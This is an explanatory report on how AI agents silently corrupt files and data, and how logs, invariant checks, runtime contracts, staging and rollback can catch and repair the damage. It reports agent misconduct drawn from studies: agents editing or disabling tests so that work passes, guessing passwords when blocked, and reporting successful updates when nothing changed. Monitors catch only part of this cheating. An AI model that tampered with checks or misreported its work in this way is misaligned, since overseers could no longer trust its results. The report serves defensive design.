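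How much the treasurer learns depends on the optional fields. A valid record can contain little more than a date and a note that an AI wrote lines 1 to 50. The format has no dedicated field for the files the agent read or for who approved the edit. It also doesn't specify where to store the records, so the link to the conversation works only as long as somebody keeps the conversation. Line numbers refer to the file after the edit, so if an agent deletes T4, no line is left to mark.

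None of this is a fault in a format meant for attribution, and Cursor explicitly excludes judging the quality of contributions. For agents that change files through scripts, Cursor suggests comparing snapshots taken before and after the script runs, which fits the case for recording effects as well as commands.

An open-source tool called agentdiff writes a signed record for each commit, with the agent's name, the model, the line numbers and an excerpt from the prompt. The excerpt may be too short for the club, since one that stops after "change Printing to Publicity" omits "and change nothing else".

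### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the EU's AI Act will require AI systems that it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks and monitor how the system works.

The article lists specific log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't explicitly require any system to keep the old version of a record it changes, so a log could comply and still not help restore a refund.

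The duty hasn't started. Under the 2026 amendments, which EUR-Lex publishes, it applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the lack of technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

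A club's bookkeeping agent is very unlikely to count as high-risk. An organisation that does use a high-risk system will have to keep its logs for at least six months, according to BAUER GROUP's compliance page, *Record-Keeping*. That may be too short for errors that go unnoticed. If the club adds up its spending only once a year, the log that explains Edit D could be gone before anyone finds the error.

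### Pharmaceutical records

Drug makers have worked under stricter rules for much longer. The US rule for electronic records, eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems*, requires companies to use secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails that independently record when an operator creates, modifies or deletes a record. Under the same rule, "Record changes shall not obscure previously recorded information."

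The rule covers every change, whatever the motive, so a company doesn't have to decide whether a wrong value was an error or fraud before the audit trail applies. This suits the industry because, according to R&D World, most of its data problems come from poor or outdated working practices and only a minority from falsification.

*Good manufacturing practice (GMP) data integrity* (2015), from the UK medicines regulator MHRA, requires records to be attributable, which rules out shared logins that can't distinguish one person from another. An agent that runs under the treasurer's account creates the same problem as one that signs with the treasurer's key, so it needs its own account. The US rule also requires written policies that hold individuals accountable for actions under their electronic signatures.

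Under the US rule, the club would keep A. Rossi's name, the 210 and the time of each change. The rule would help less with Edit D because it doesn't require anyone to keep the request, and without the request the change from Printing to Publications looks normal.

This clause has been in force since 1997, but Gabriel Buta, writing on the blog of the pharmaceutical engineering society ISPE, calls it one of the most under-implemented in the field. Many teams log who changed what and when, and assume that is enough.

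European regulators are updating their equivalent, Annex 11. PIC/S's *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4* describes stronger controls on audit trails and a new annex on AI in the manufacture of medicines. The work is slow, with about 2,900 comments on Annex 11 to review, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations ongoing changes and what lies ahead*.

### A log doesn't raise the alarm

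The backward trace began when A. Rossi asked about a missing refund. For two months, the log had held everything needed to find Edit C, but nobody had looked, and perhaps nobody will ever look for Edit D.

A harness can query the log automatically after each session, for instance by comparing each transaction with its earlier version, but somebody has to decide beforehand what to look for.

### How much to keep

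A complete record can get very large if the harness stores it carelessly. The harness resends the whole conversation at every step, so if each of *n* steps adds *k* tokens, storing every prompt in full takes

*k* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2

tokens, while storing only the additions takes *k* · *n*. For 200 steps of 1,000 tokens each, that is 20.1 million tokens compared with 200,000. The harness can rebuild every prompt from the additions, provided it also records each point at which it replaced part of the conversation with a summary. Files that the agent reads repeatedly need storing only once per version.

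*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests another way to shrink the record, by keeping full provenance for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. But requests that look harmless can lead to unintended edits, as in Edit B, where renaming a category changed a refund. It would be safer to judge risk by what the agent can change. A session that can write to the whole ledger would then get a full record, however small the request.

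### What a history gives away

A record that includes everything the agent read also includes any passwords, bank details and private messages in that material. Anyone who can read the record can see them, so the club has to protect it at least as carefully as the most sensitive file the agent opened.

Histories can also reveal what people have deliberately removed. Zhang, Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *Nothing to See Here*, note that tracked changes, comments and failed redactions have long exposed text that writers meant to delete. Their experiments measure how often a model mentions a deletion in the finished document, for example in a code comment that repeats the password it has just removed, so the rates they report can't be used to estimate how often logs leak.

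In one of their cases, a developer asked ChatGPT to rewrite a web page and then pasted the conversation into the commit message, which made the whole exchange public. The exchange doesn't seem to have revealed anything sensitive, but it easily could have. Tools that store prompts in a project's permanent history create a similar risk, since everyone who copies the project gets the prompts too.

Repair and confidentiality can conflict. Suppose A. Rossi's bank details are in the ledger by mistake, and the treasurer has the agent delete them. Reversing the deletion, if it turns out to be wrong, requires a copy of the old text in the provenance record, but A. Rossi wants that text gone.

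The club can keep old text outside the log, encrypted with a separate key for each entry, and put only a hash in the log. Destroying a key later makes that text unreadable without altering the log. The hash must include random data, which has to be destroyed along with the key. Otherwise, anyone could recover a short value such as 210 by hashing every likely amount and comparing the results. Once the key is destroyed, the treasurer can still see that a session changed the entry but can't restore the old text, so it makes sense to keep the key until someone has confirmed the deletion.

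## Which corruptions can invariant checks catch?

Once the club stores the old ledger, a program can compare it with the new one after every session. The program needs rules, called invariants, about which ledgers and which changes are acceptable. A state invariant, I(*s*), is a condition on a single version *s*, such as "every transaction adds up to zero". A transition invariant, R(*s*, *s*′), is a condition on the versions before and after an edit, such as "no payee has changed".

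A state invariant is convenient because checking it requires only the new file, but it can't catch Edits B, C and D because each produces a ledger that could have been correct for some club.

### Five kinds of check on the club's ledger

A format rule describes a well-formed file. In the ledger, every leg needs an account name, a sign and a number. This rule catches a garbled file, but all four faulty edits pass it.

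A conservation rule requires some quantity to stay fixed. The balance check is one, and it catches only Edit A. The club can also apply a conservation rule between versions. A rename moves no money, so closing cash should be the same before and after. Edit B raises closing cash from 170 to 260, so it fails this check.

A frame condition protects everything outside the task. If *S* is the set of fields that the task may change, then for every field *f* outside *S*,

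*s*′(*f*) = *s*(*f*)

For the rename, *S* contains only T3's category. The check therefore catches Edits A, B and C, as comparing transaction hashes did, and it also catches changes to T3's amounts. It has to cover fields that exist in only one of the two versions, or an agent could delete T1 or add a fifth transaction unnoticed.

A round-trip check undoes the edit and compares the result with the original. If a model undoes the edit, the check will probably miss Edit D, as it could in DELEGATE-52. An ordinary program that looks for the exact word "Publicity" wouldn't find it and would report an error. Round trips suit reversible jobs, such as converting a ledger to another format. For edits that would lose information, Laban and colleagues had the model save that information separately, for example by recording the original order of a document's sections in another file. They also point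 out that a failed round trip doesn't show which step went wrong, so a harness that relied on round trips might reject a correct edit because of a mistake in undoing it.

Reconciliation compares the data with an outside source. Checking the ledger against the bank's balance exposes Edit B but not Edit A, whose cash leg is still right. If the bank statement names the recipient of each transfer, comparing it with the ledger line by line would also expose Edit C.

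| Check | Edit A | Edit B | Edit C | Edit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every leg is well formed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Each transaction adds up to zero | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Closing cash matches the bank's 170 | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| A model undoes the rename | Caught | Caught | Caught | Probably missed |
| Only T3's category may change | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed |
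| T3's category is now "Publicity" | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |

The last check catches Edit D because it takes the new name from the request. The last two checks completely specify the correct ledger, so a program that can run them could also have done the rename. Invariants are more useful when it is easier to say what must stay the same than what the result should be. If the treasurer asks for clearer notes on each transaction, nobody can specify the right notes in advance, but a frame condition can still catch any change to an amount or payee.

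### Frame conditions on larger jobs

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) applies a frame condition to agents that work with copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. It compares snapshots of the service's database from before and after each task and lists every record the agent added, deleted or changed. Each difference must match an expected change or involve only ignored fields, such as the time of the last update. Any other difference counts as a side effect, and the agent gets no credit for the task even if it did everything the user asked.

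This is stricter than τ-bench, an earlier benchmark that, according to Pysklo and colleagues, checks whether the agent reached the goal but not whether it changed anything unrelated. The nine models they tested passed between 29% and 76% of the 224 tasks when given no documentation for the services. Those rates don't show how often agents broke the frame condition, because an agent could also fail a task by not finishing it.

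A frame condition protects less of the data as the task gets broader. If the treasurer asks for all amounts to be converted to euros, the frame condition covers only names, dates and categories, because every amount is supposed to change. The amounts need their own transition invariant, which requires each new amount to equal the old one times the exchange rate, rounded to the cent.

A check that each amount was converted at the right rate can conflict with a check that the transaction balances. At a rate of 0.8517, a payment of 10.00 becomes 8.52 when rounded to the cent. If the payment covers three expenses of 3.00, 3.00 and 4.00, they become 2.56, 2.56 and 3.41, which add up to 8.53. The transaction is out by a cent even though the agent converted every amount correctly. Someone has to decide where to record that cent, or the balance check will reject correct work.

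### Comparing meaning instead of text

Like a hash, a frame condition that compares raw text flags harmless changes, such as writing 210 as 210.00. A program can avoid this by parsing both versions of the file into named fields and comparing those fields.

Laban and colleagues wrote a parser for each of the 52 fields of work in DELEGATE-52. The one for recipes extracts the ingredients (with their names, quantities and units), the steps and the tips. A second program scores each part for similarity from 0 to 1 and combines the scores:

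similarity = 0.4 × ingredients + 0.4 × steps + 0.2 × tips

In the benchmark's butter example, turning "200 g" into "0.2 kg" takes four single-character changes and turning it into "800 g" takes only one, so counting changed characters would rate the equivalent amount as the larger error. Once the quantity and unit have been parsed separately, a program can calculate that 0.2 kg is the same amount and 800 g is four times as much.

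A similarity score suits a benchmark, but a harness that guards real files should require every protected field to match. Suppose a recipe has 20 ingredients and the ingredient score is the share that match. That score has a weight of 0.4 in the overall score, so one wrong ingredient lowers the overall score by 0.4/20, from 1 to 0.98, which still meets Laban and colleagues' standard for a "ready" model.

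The check also can't detect changes to anything the parser discards. If the ledger's parser skips comments, an agent could delete the note "A. Rossi still owes a receipt" and every field would still match. Laban and colleagues looked for such gaps by removing parts of documents and checking that the score fell in proportion, but they acknowledge that some gaps probably remain. A safer harness would also compare the skipped text character by character, though this would cause some false alarms.

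### Can a model judge whether the meaning has changed?

Writing a parser for every file type is a lot of work, so a general method that did as well would be useful. Laban and colleagues compared several general methods with their parser-based scores on 9,851 edited documents. The methods included counting shared text, comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), and asking GPT 5.4 to rate from 0 to 100 how well the meaning was preserved.

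About half of the documents were easy to score because they had become much longer or shorter. On the rest, whose length had changed by no more than 20%, GPT 5.4 did best, but its ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.474 with the parser-based scores. Squaring this gives the share of variance it captured:

0.474<sup>2</sup> ≈ 22%

The simpler text measures had correlations of about 0.40, explaining 16% of the variance. Across all the documents, including the easy ones, GPT 5.4's correlation was 0.634, explaining about 40% of the variance.

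Text measures penalized harmless rewording. Embeddings and model judges scored documents too highly when they looked right but contained serious errors, which is the worse fault in a check for silent corruption.

This comparison may be somewhat unfair to the judge. It treats the parsers as correct, so any parser error counts against the judge, and newer models would probably do better. The judge also had to rate a whole document with one number, and judges seem to do better when an expert has listed what to look for. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* reports that an AI judge agreed with expert graders 97% of the time when accountants had written an average of 13.7 marking criteria for each task. Agreement and correlation aren't comparable measures, and experts won't write a criterion for a surname that nobody expected to change. Still, the result suggests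 that a model judge is better used to answer specific questions, such as whether T3's new category matches the request, than to say whether a file still looks right.

### Where the rules come from

The treasurer can write the club's rules in an afternoon. Larger organisations already have many such rules in their database schemas, which describe what each table may contain. A schema can require every payment to have an amount, or every refund to refer to an existing member.

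Ordinary schemas are worse at enforcing rules that involve several rows. Even "the legs add up to zero" is such a rule if the club's database stores each leg in its own row. In *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, Kalumin and Deshpande (2026) explain that the SQL standard has included a command for general rules since 1992, but they know of only one major database system that supports it, with significant limits. Developers therefore put these rules in the application that sits in front of the database. An agent that writes its own database commands bypasses the application, so its edits aren't checked against those rules.

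Kalumin and Deshpande tested whether the agent could apply the rules itself. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra to write commands for six updates, each subject to a rule missing from the schema, such as a limit of five students per adviser. When the prompt didn't mention the rules, none of the 60 commands checked anything, which is hardly surprising. When the prompt listed all the rules, the results were:

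| What the command did | Trials out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Changed nothing if the update would break the rule, and reported no error | 40 |
| Raised an error if the update would break the rule | 15 |
| Had no check | 4 |
| The model returned nothing | 1 |

The first outcome protects the data but can mislead the user, because the agent may report a successful update when nothing has changed. Some of the commands that did raise an error could still fail if two agents wrote at the same time, since each might check the data before the other saved its change. Kalumin and Deshpande conclude that the database should hold the rules and enforce them on every writer. They built an extension that does this for several kinds of cross-table rules, and it ran up to 2.41 times as fast as the best correct existing method.

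A program can also infer rules from past behaviour. Daikon pioneered this approach, according to *Can Formal Specifications Be Synthesized from Tests Alone?* (2026). It records the values of variables while a program runs, tests conditions built from a fixed set of templates, and keeps those that held every time. Given the club's old ledgers, such a tool might find that every transaction adds up to zero. It might also find that no refund has ever exceeded 250. That limit is a coincidence, and a check based on it would flag the next honest claim for 300.

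Language models can propose invariants that no template covers. *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (2026) presents Oca, a tool in which a model suggests invariants after reading the code and the tool discards any that fail when the program runs. When used to test software, the surviving invariants exposed 9 of 25 real bugs, while Daikon's exposed 4.

More invariants aren't always better. In *SemLoc* (2026), a study of finding faulty lines in programs, Daikon inferred 78.0 invariants per program, while models wrote 3.4. The models' invariants ranked the faulty line first in 32.2% of programs, compared with 3.8% for Daikon's. Adding Daikon's invariants to one model's lowered its success rate from 38.4% to 31.1%, because the extra invariants raised alarms in the wrong places. The models had an advantage, though, because they were given the failing tests, while Daikon used only passing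 runs.

*LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (2026) points out that Daikon captures what the current version of a program does, whereas a model can also read the documentation and infer what the developer intended. This is a deeper problem with using Daikon here, because if the club's agent has been filing printing bills under "Publications" for a year, the past data will support the mistake. A model that reads the treasurer's instructions might avoid this, but the club shouldn't let the model that edits the ledger also write its rules, because the same misunderstanding could affect both.

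### Contracts that a program checks while the agent works

The checks so far look at a file after the agent has edited it. A runtime contract applies to each tool call, with a precondition that must hold before the call and a postcondition that must hold afterwards. Programmers have used contracts for decades, but *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) explains that they don't transfer directly to agents, whose instructions are in ordinary language and whose behaviour varies from run to run. It therefore requires an agent to keep to its contract with a certain probability. For the ledger, the harness can do better, because it can test the finished edit with an ordinary program however unpredictable the agent was.

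*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) ranks rules by how firmly a program enforces them. A prompt-only rule is just an instruction to the model, such as "don't touch T4". A code-checked rule has a program that rejects or repairs any violation. A capability-bound rule is one the model has no way to break. The club's ledger has this last kind of protection if rename_category is the agent's only way to write to it.

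*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent test of code-checked rules. The system turns a written policy into formal rules. For example, one airline rule requires a refund amount to come from the agent's earlier lookup of the same reservation. Before acting, the agent writes a plan, and an automatic prover checks that following it can't break a rule. A monitor then checks each tool call and blocks any that would break a rule.

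They tried this with four models on 207 tasks, and no agent broke a rule. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four, as percentages of tasks:

| Tasks | Completed, no guardrail | Completed without breaking a rule, no guardrail | Completed without breaking a rule, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | 64.0 | 52.0 | 88.0 |
| Retail orders | 53.5 | 46.5 | 90.4 |
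| Files, documents and terminal work | 30.2 | 11.6 | 18.6 |

The rules that blocked the agents were also used to count violations, which makes the perfect record on rules less impressive. He and colleagues also corrected some badly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The gain in completed tasks is more informative. It seems to come largely from the plan, which gives the agent another route when the monitor blocks a call.

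GPT-5.4-mini agents with proven plans but no monitor still broke the rules 12 times on the 50 airline tasks, since a plan may be only partly proven and an agent can depart from it.

The table also shows that an agent can fail a task without breaking any rule, which limits what any set of rules can catch. With Soteria, Opus 4.6 failed this way on about a tenth of the airline and retail tasks and on most of the others. Edit D is one such failure.

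Other contract systems check narrower things. *ToolContractGate* (2026) compares each request with an approved description of the tool and catches calls that name the wrong tool or leave out a required field. It also has a shadow mode that lets every call through but records which ones it would have blocked, so a developer can look for false alarms before enforcing the rules. *StateWise* (2026) checks stored notes before an agent relies on them and repairs any that are out of date. With corrupted notes, its agents got 93.3% of cases right, compared with 38.7% for an ordinary agent. That could help the club if an old note in the agent's memory gave A. Rossi's refund as 120.

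### Rules that are too weak

A check can run perfectly and still test the wrong condition. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) gives a clear example from a database in which an agent may delete an item only if no other record refers to it. The researchers tried three checks and measured how often the item was gone while a reference to it remained:

| Check before deleting | Reference already saved | Another writer adds a reference at the same moment |
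|---|---|---|
| Look only at the item's own row | 100% | 100% |
| Also look for references | 0% | 100% |
| Also make other writers wait | 0% | 0% |

The second check looks complete, and it would pass any test with only one writer. The third added about 0.2 milliseconds to the typical deletion, so there was little reason to use a weaker check. The club has the same problem if two agents edit the ledger at once, because one agent's check may compare the new version with an old one that the other agent has just replaced.

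Frame conditions catch only edits outside the scope they are given. If the harness puts "the ledger file" in scope for the rename, all four faulty edits pass. If it puts every category in scope, the agent can also rename T4's category by mistake without failing the check. An ignore list has the same weakness, since an agent can put a wrong value into an ignored field undetected.

The agent shouldn't decide the scope after the edit, because it could then include whatever it happened to change. A model could propose the scope beforehand, and the harness could show it to the treasurer as "May change: category of T3". The treasurer can check this quickly for a rename. For a request to tidy up the whole ledger, an accurate scope would include almost everything, so the frame condition would protect very little.

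### When agents change the tests

A check is unreliable if the agent can edit it. If the club keeps its balance check as a script in the same folder as the ledger, an agent that has made Edit A could change the script to accept differences of up to 100. T4, which is out by 90, would then pass.

Software tests have the same problem. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls it test-oracle tampering, which includes weakening a test, skipping it, or changing the answer it expects. Zhong and colleagues found cases in their public reports where agents changed tests to make them pass instead of fixing the program.

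In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests to contradict the written specification, then told agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. An agent could therefore pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of realistic software tasks but on only 2.9% of a matching set of short programming puzzles.

They also tried several remedies:

- **Read-only tests** stop an agent from editing them, but it can still write a program that recognises the test and returns the expected answer.
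- **Hidden tests** cut cheating to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, honest tasks.
- **Stricter instructions** to stop and explain any faulty test lowered GPT-5's cheating on one set of puzzles from 92% to 1%. They helped much less on realistic software.
- **A way to ask for human help** lowered GPT-5's cheating on another set of software tasks from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.
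- **A second model as monitor** detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on puzzles and only 42% to 65% on the realistic tasks.

These models are old, and impossible tasks are meant to provoke cheating. On more ordinary work, *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) found little sign of cheating in four coding agents. The agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps because the task asked for new tests. None added a marker to skip a test, and no new version of a program passed its own tests while failing the original ones.

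In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models repair tasks with obstacles such as a read-only folder. After an agent had seen enough evidence that it was stuck, it tried something unacceptable, such as guessing a password or disabling a test, in 3.89% of runs. When agents had a tool for handing the problem to a person, the rate fell to 0.68%.

The club can keep its checks outside the folders that the agent can write to and always run the original versions. Similarly, a software harness can run the old tests as well as the agent's new ones. When a change in behaviour makes an old test wrong, a person should approve the new expected answer.

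### Missed errors and false alarms

Even a good check produces errors of its own, and how much they matter depends on how common bad edits are. Suppose agents make 1,000 edits, of which 50 are bad. A check catches 90% of the bad edits and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad edits | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Good edits | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

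About 70% of the alarms are real (45 of 64), and only about one accepted edit in 190 is bad, so the check is well worth having. If a better agent makes only 5 bad edits in 1,000, the same check raises 4 or 5 true alarms and about 20 false ones, which means fewer than one alarm in five is real. People who mostly see false alarms tend to stop reading them carefully, so a check can become less useful as the agent improves.

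The missed edits also tend to be alike. If 45 of the 50 bad edits change something outside the task and the other 5 are like Edit D, a frame condition will catch 90% of them, and running it again will miss the same 5. A second check that compares the new name with the request could catch those. But if it also wrongly flags 2% of good edits, independently of the first check, false alarms rise from 19 to about 38.

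Exact comparison of parsed fields should rarely raise a false alarm when the scope is right. Most false alarms will come from a wrong scope or an outdated rule. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) found that a program which blocks an agent's actions also blocks correct ones when its own record of the task is wrong. Blocking helped when failures were frequent and the record was enough to resolve them, but it could do harm when the right action depended on a judgment that couldn't be made from the record.

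If the harness automatically sends every alarm back to the agent, the 19 false alarms will tell the agent that correct work is wrong. Mao and colleagues found that agents often respond to such complaints by breaking what was right. It is safer to hold a flagged edit outside the real ledger until the treasurer has looked at it.

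## How do staging, snapshots and rollback limit the damage?

Every check on the club's ledger misses some bad edits, so the treasurer also needs a way to restore a correct version. Security guidance treats recovery as part of integrity. *Data Integrity*, a NIST practice guide (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020), counts honest mistakes among the threats to an organisation's data, alongside ransomware and malicious insiders. The guide follows a NIST framework with five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), and its list of useful tools includes backups, secure storage, logging and integrity monitoring. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has published a separate guide on recovering from data corruption.

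The guides are mostly written with attacks in mind. After a ransomware attack, an organisation knows that it has lost its files and roughly when. But nobody knows that Edit C removed A. Rossi's name, so nobody can tell which copy of the ledger to restore. The newest copy may be a bad choice. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a technically sound snapshot can still contain a document that failed validation.

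### How YoloFS holds changes back

Staging means keeping changes in a separate place until somebody accepts them. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem called YoloFS that does this with everything an agent writes. If the club's agent used it, the rename would go like this:

1. The harness runs the agent's commands inside YoloFS, so every read and write passes through it.
2. When the agent opens the ledger for writing, YoloFS copies it to a separate store. The agent edits the copy, and the real ledger stays as it was.
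3. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.
4. If something looks wrong, the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can also reverse a mistaken return.
5. At the end, the treasurer reviews the changes and either commits them to the real disk or discards them. The agent can't commit its own changes.

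Undo can't make a password secret again once an agent has read it, so YoloFS prompts the user when an agent tries to open something the rules leave undecided. The user can decide for that request only or set a lasting rule, and can change the rules while the agent works. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access.

Staging, snapshots and rollback add little computing time. On a job that included building the Linux kernel, YoloFS was as fast as an ordinary filesystem, apart from the 3.5 seconds it took to commit more than 100,000 files.

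### Which mistakes the agent caught

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tiny projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a linter (a program that checks code for style and likely faults) deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, let the damage happen in 10 of the 11. With YoloFS, the agent detected and reversed the damage in eight, although nobody had told it to look for any.

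In the other three, the real files were safe because YoloFS hadn't yet committed the changes, but the agent had accepted them:

- **Deployment:** a script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original. The agent noticed the deletion and took it for a normal part of deployment.
- **Installation:** a setup script replaced two settings files with defaults, which the agent considered safe and expected.
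- **Repairing settings:** a program reset the settings it was supposed to fix. The agent read the new files and took the changes for fixes.

In all three, the damage looked like part of the job, whereas linters don't normally delete files. The club's four edits are more like the three that the agent missed. After any of them, the summary would show the ledger as the only changed file, just as it would after a correct rename, so the treasurer's review is the main protection.

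On 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting a file, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. Interruptions fell from an average of 0.9 per task to 0.4, the same as for Codex. An interruption here means that the agent had to wait for the user, so the final review isn't counted.

### Agents rarely repair their own mistakes

Without snapshots, an agent has to repair a mistake with its ordinary tools. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 errors that agents made while attempting tasks. In one, an agent turned on roaming for the wrong phone line and got a success message. The study restored the situation just after each error and had up to 12 models continue from there.

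The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered in 16% of runs without help and in 27% with a repair plan. To fully recover, an agent had to correct the error without causing other damage and finish the task. In settings with a user, it also had to admit the error. Telling most models that there was an error, or where it was, made almost no difference. Dokme and colleagues proved that 15 of the 129 errors were impossible to fix.

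Passing the task's test was a poor sign that the agent had cleaned up. In simulated phone apps, 40 of the 84 passing runs left the original error in place, including duplicate payments. A harness that takes a snapshot before each command avoids part of this problem, because someone can restore the old state even if the agent never notices the error.

### What each kind of undo restores

The club may already have several ways to go back, and they cover different things:

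| Method | What it restores | What it can't restore, or loses |
|---|---|---|
| Staging | The real files, which never changed | Anything the user has already committed |
| Git | Any committed version of the files it tracks | Uncommitted work, ignored files and files outside the project |
| Database transaction | The data as it was when the transaction began | Anything the database has already committed |
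| Filesystem snapshot | A folder or a whole disk at one moment | Other people's later work in the same place |
| Backup | The files at the time of the backup | All work since then |

An undo command can also fail to undo the intended change. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested several such commands. One database tool committed each update before it returned, so a later rollback had nothing to reverse. In Git, they tried to undo an agent's commit by moving the branch back one commit after a colleague had added another. This removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

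### Other systems that give agents an undo

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe agents that repair failing cloud services. Before a repair, the system records the current state, *s*<sub>pre</sub>. The agent then runs up to 20 commands, which lead to a new state, *s*<sub>post</sub>. A severity score μ adds up alerts, broken service guarantees and lost machines, with a weight for each. The system keeps the repair only if

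μ(*s*<sub>post</sub>) ≤ μ(*s*<sub>pre</sub>)

and otherwise undoes it. Things may get worse partway, for instance if severity goes from 12 to 18 and then down to 9. The system refuses any action that has no undo, or replaces it with one that does, such as moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many problems as earlier agents did, though with models that are now old, such as GPT-4o.

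This rule depends on what the severity score measures. If the club's score were the number of unbalanced transactions, the system would undo only Edit A. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) has a more general version of this dependence, since it commits an agent's work only if the work meets the task's conditions and preserves all the invariants.

*Cordon* stages local changes and holds outgoing messages in an outbox until it has checked the whole task. In a test of 45 workflows that would have broken a policy, it stopped all 45 before they had any permanent effect, while adaptations of existing defences stopped 14. Its median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds, so rolling back adds little delay. *AgentRewind* (2026) rewinds the agent's conversation and its environment together so that they stay consistent. It also saves a note of what went wrong, so the agent is less likely to repeat the mistake.

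### How often to check

A snapshot helps only if somebody finds out that the current version is bad, and checking takes time. The results that Laban and colleagues report for GPT 5.4 allow a rough estimate of how often it is worth doing. After the first round trip, 13.9% of runs had suffered a critical failure (a loss of at least 10 points). After the tenth, 55.2% had. So 86.1% of runs were still intact after one round trip and 44.8% after ten. If *p* is the average chance that an intact run fails in each of the nine later round trips, then

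0.861 × (1 − *p*)<sup>9</sup> = 0.448

and *p* is about 7%. The figures in between suggest that the risk fell from about 10% per round trip early on to about 5% towards the end, perhaps because the most difficult documents failed first.

Suppose the harness keeps a snapshot after every round trip and has a check that reliably spots critical failures. It could run the check every time or only at the end:

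| | Check after every round trip | Check once at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | 10 | 1, plus 3 or 4 if it fails |
| Average round trips to redo | 0.8 | 3.7 |

The 0.8 is the expected number of failures (0.139 + 9 × 0.07), each of which loses one round trip. With a single check at the end, a failure spoils its own round trip and every later one, so the loss ranges from ten round trips for a failure in the first to one for a failure in the tenth. Weighting these losses by their probabilities gives an expected loss of 3.7 round trips.

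Checking once saves about seven checks but adds about three round trips. Checking every time is therefore faster if a check takes less than about 40% as long as a round trip. An automatic comparison of ledger fields is easily that fast, but a careful reading by a person may not be. The estimate also favours the single check, because it ignores the chance that redone work fails again and any harm from people using a damaged file in the meantime.

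If the final check fails, the harness can find the first bad snapshot by binary search. It checks the fifth snapshot. If that one is bad, the first bad snapshot is among the first five, and if it is good, the first bad one is among the last five. Each further check roughly halves the remaining possibilities, so the search takes at most

⌈log<sub>2</sub> 10⌉ = 4

checks, where the brackets mean rounding up.

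This works only if damage persists. Laban and colleagues assume that errors usually survive later steps and seldom cancel out, which is reasonable for a model working alone but less safe when people also edit the file. Suppose the agent spoils T4 in version 3, the treasurer corrects it in version 5, and the agent spoils it again in version 8. Because version 5 is correct, the search moves on to version 8 and misses the error in version 3.

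### When the error comes to light too late

Suppose the club makes a backup every night and keeps each one for 30 days. A. Rossi asks about the missing refund two months after Edit C, when every remaining backup names A. Russo. A clean copy survives only if the club keeps backups for longer than it takes to discover the error. For Edit D, as with the logs, that could mean more than a year. The club could keep just one backup a month for two years, which would add only 24 small files.

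Even with a clean copy, restoring the whole ledger would be a poor repair. If the club has entered 25 transactions since the bad edit, restoring the old file would correct the one name but also delete those transactions.

A three-way merge avoids this by comparing the ledger before the agent's edit, just after it, and now. If T4 hasn't changed since the agent's edit, the program restores the old T4. It keeps the 25 new transactions because the agent's edit didn't involve them. If T4 has changed, the program stops and prompts for a decision. The treasurer would also have to limit the repair to T4, or the merge would reverse the correct rename of T3.

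Waghmare and Sufi tested two ways to undo an agent's edit on four variants of a text file. Restoring the whole file erased a colleague's later work every time. The merge removed the agent's edit and kept the later work in all four variants when the two changes were in separate paragraphs. When the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged. The test was small, but the result follows from how the methods work.

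A merge can still produce a wrong ledger without reporting a conflict. Suppose that after Edit B, the treasurer noticed that the books showed 90 more than the bank and entered a miscellaneous expense of 90 to make them match. Restoring T4 to 210 now lowers cash from 170 to 80, because the made-up expense is still there. The harness should rerun its checks after any repair.

### What nobody can undo

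Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for undoing an action exactly. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is acting must already have the power to restore it, and no outsider may have seen the changed state or acted on it. They sort actions into five classes, which the last column illustrates for the club:

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Reading the ledger |
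| R1 | Exactly restorable | Editing the ledger after saving a copy |
| R2 | Can be made good at a known, limited cost | Booking a room with a cancellation fee |
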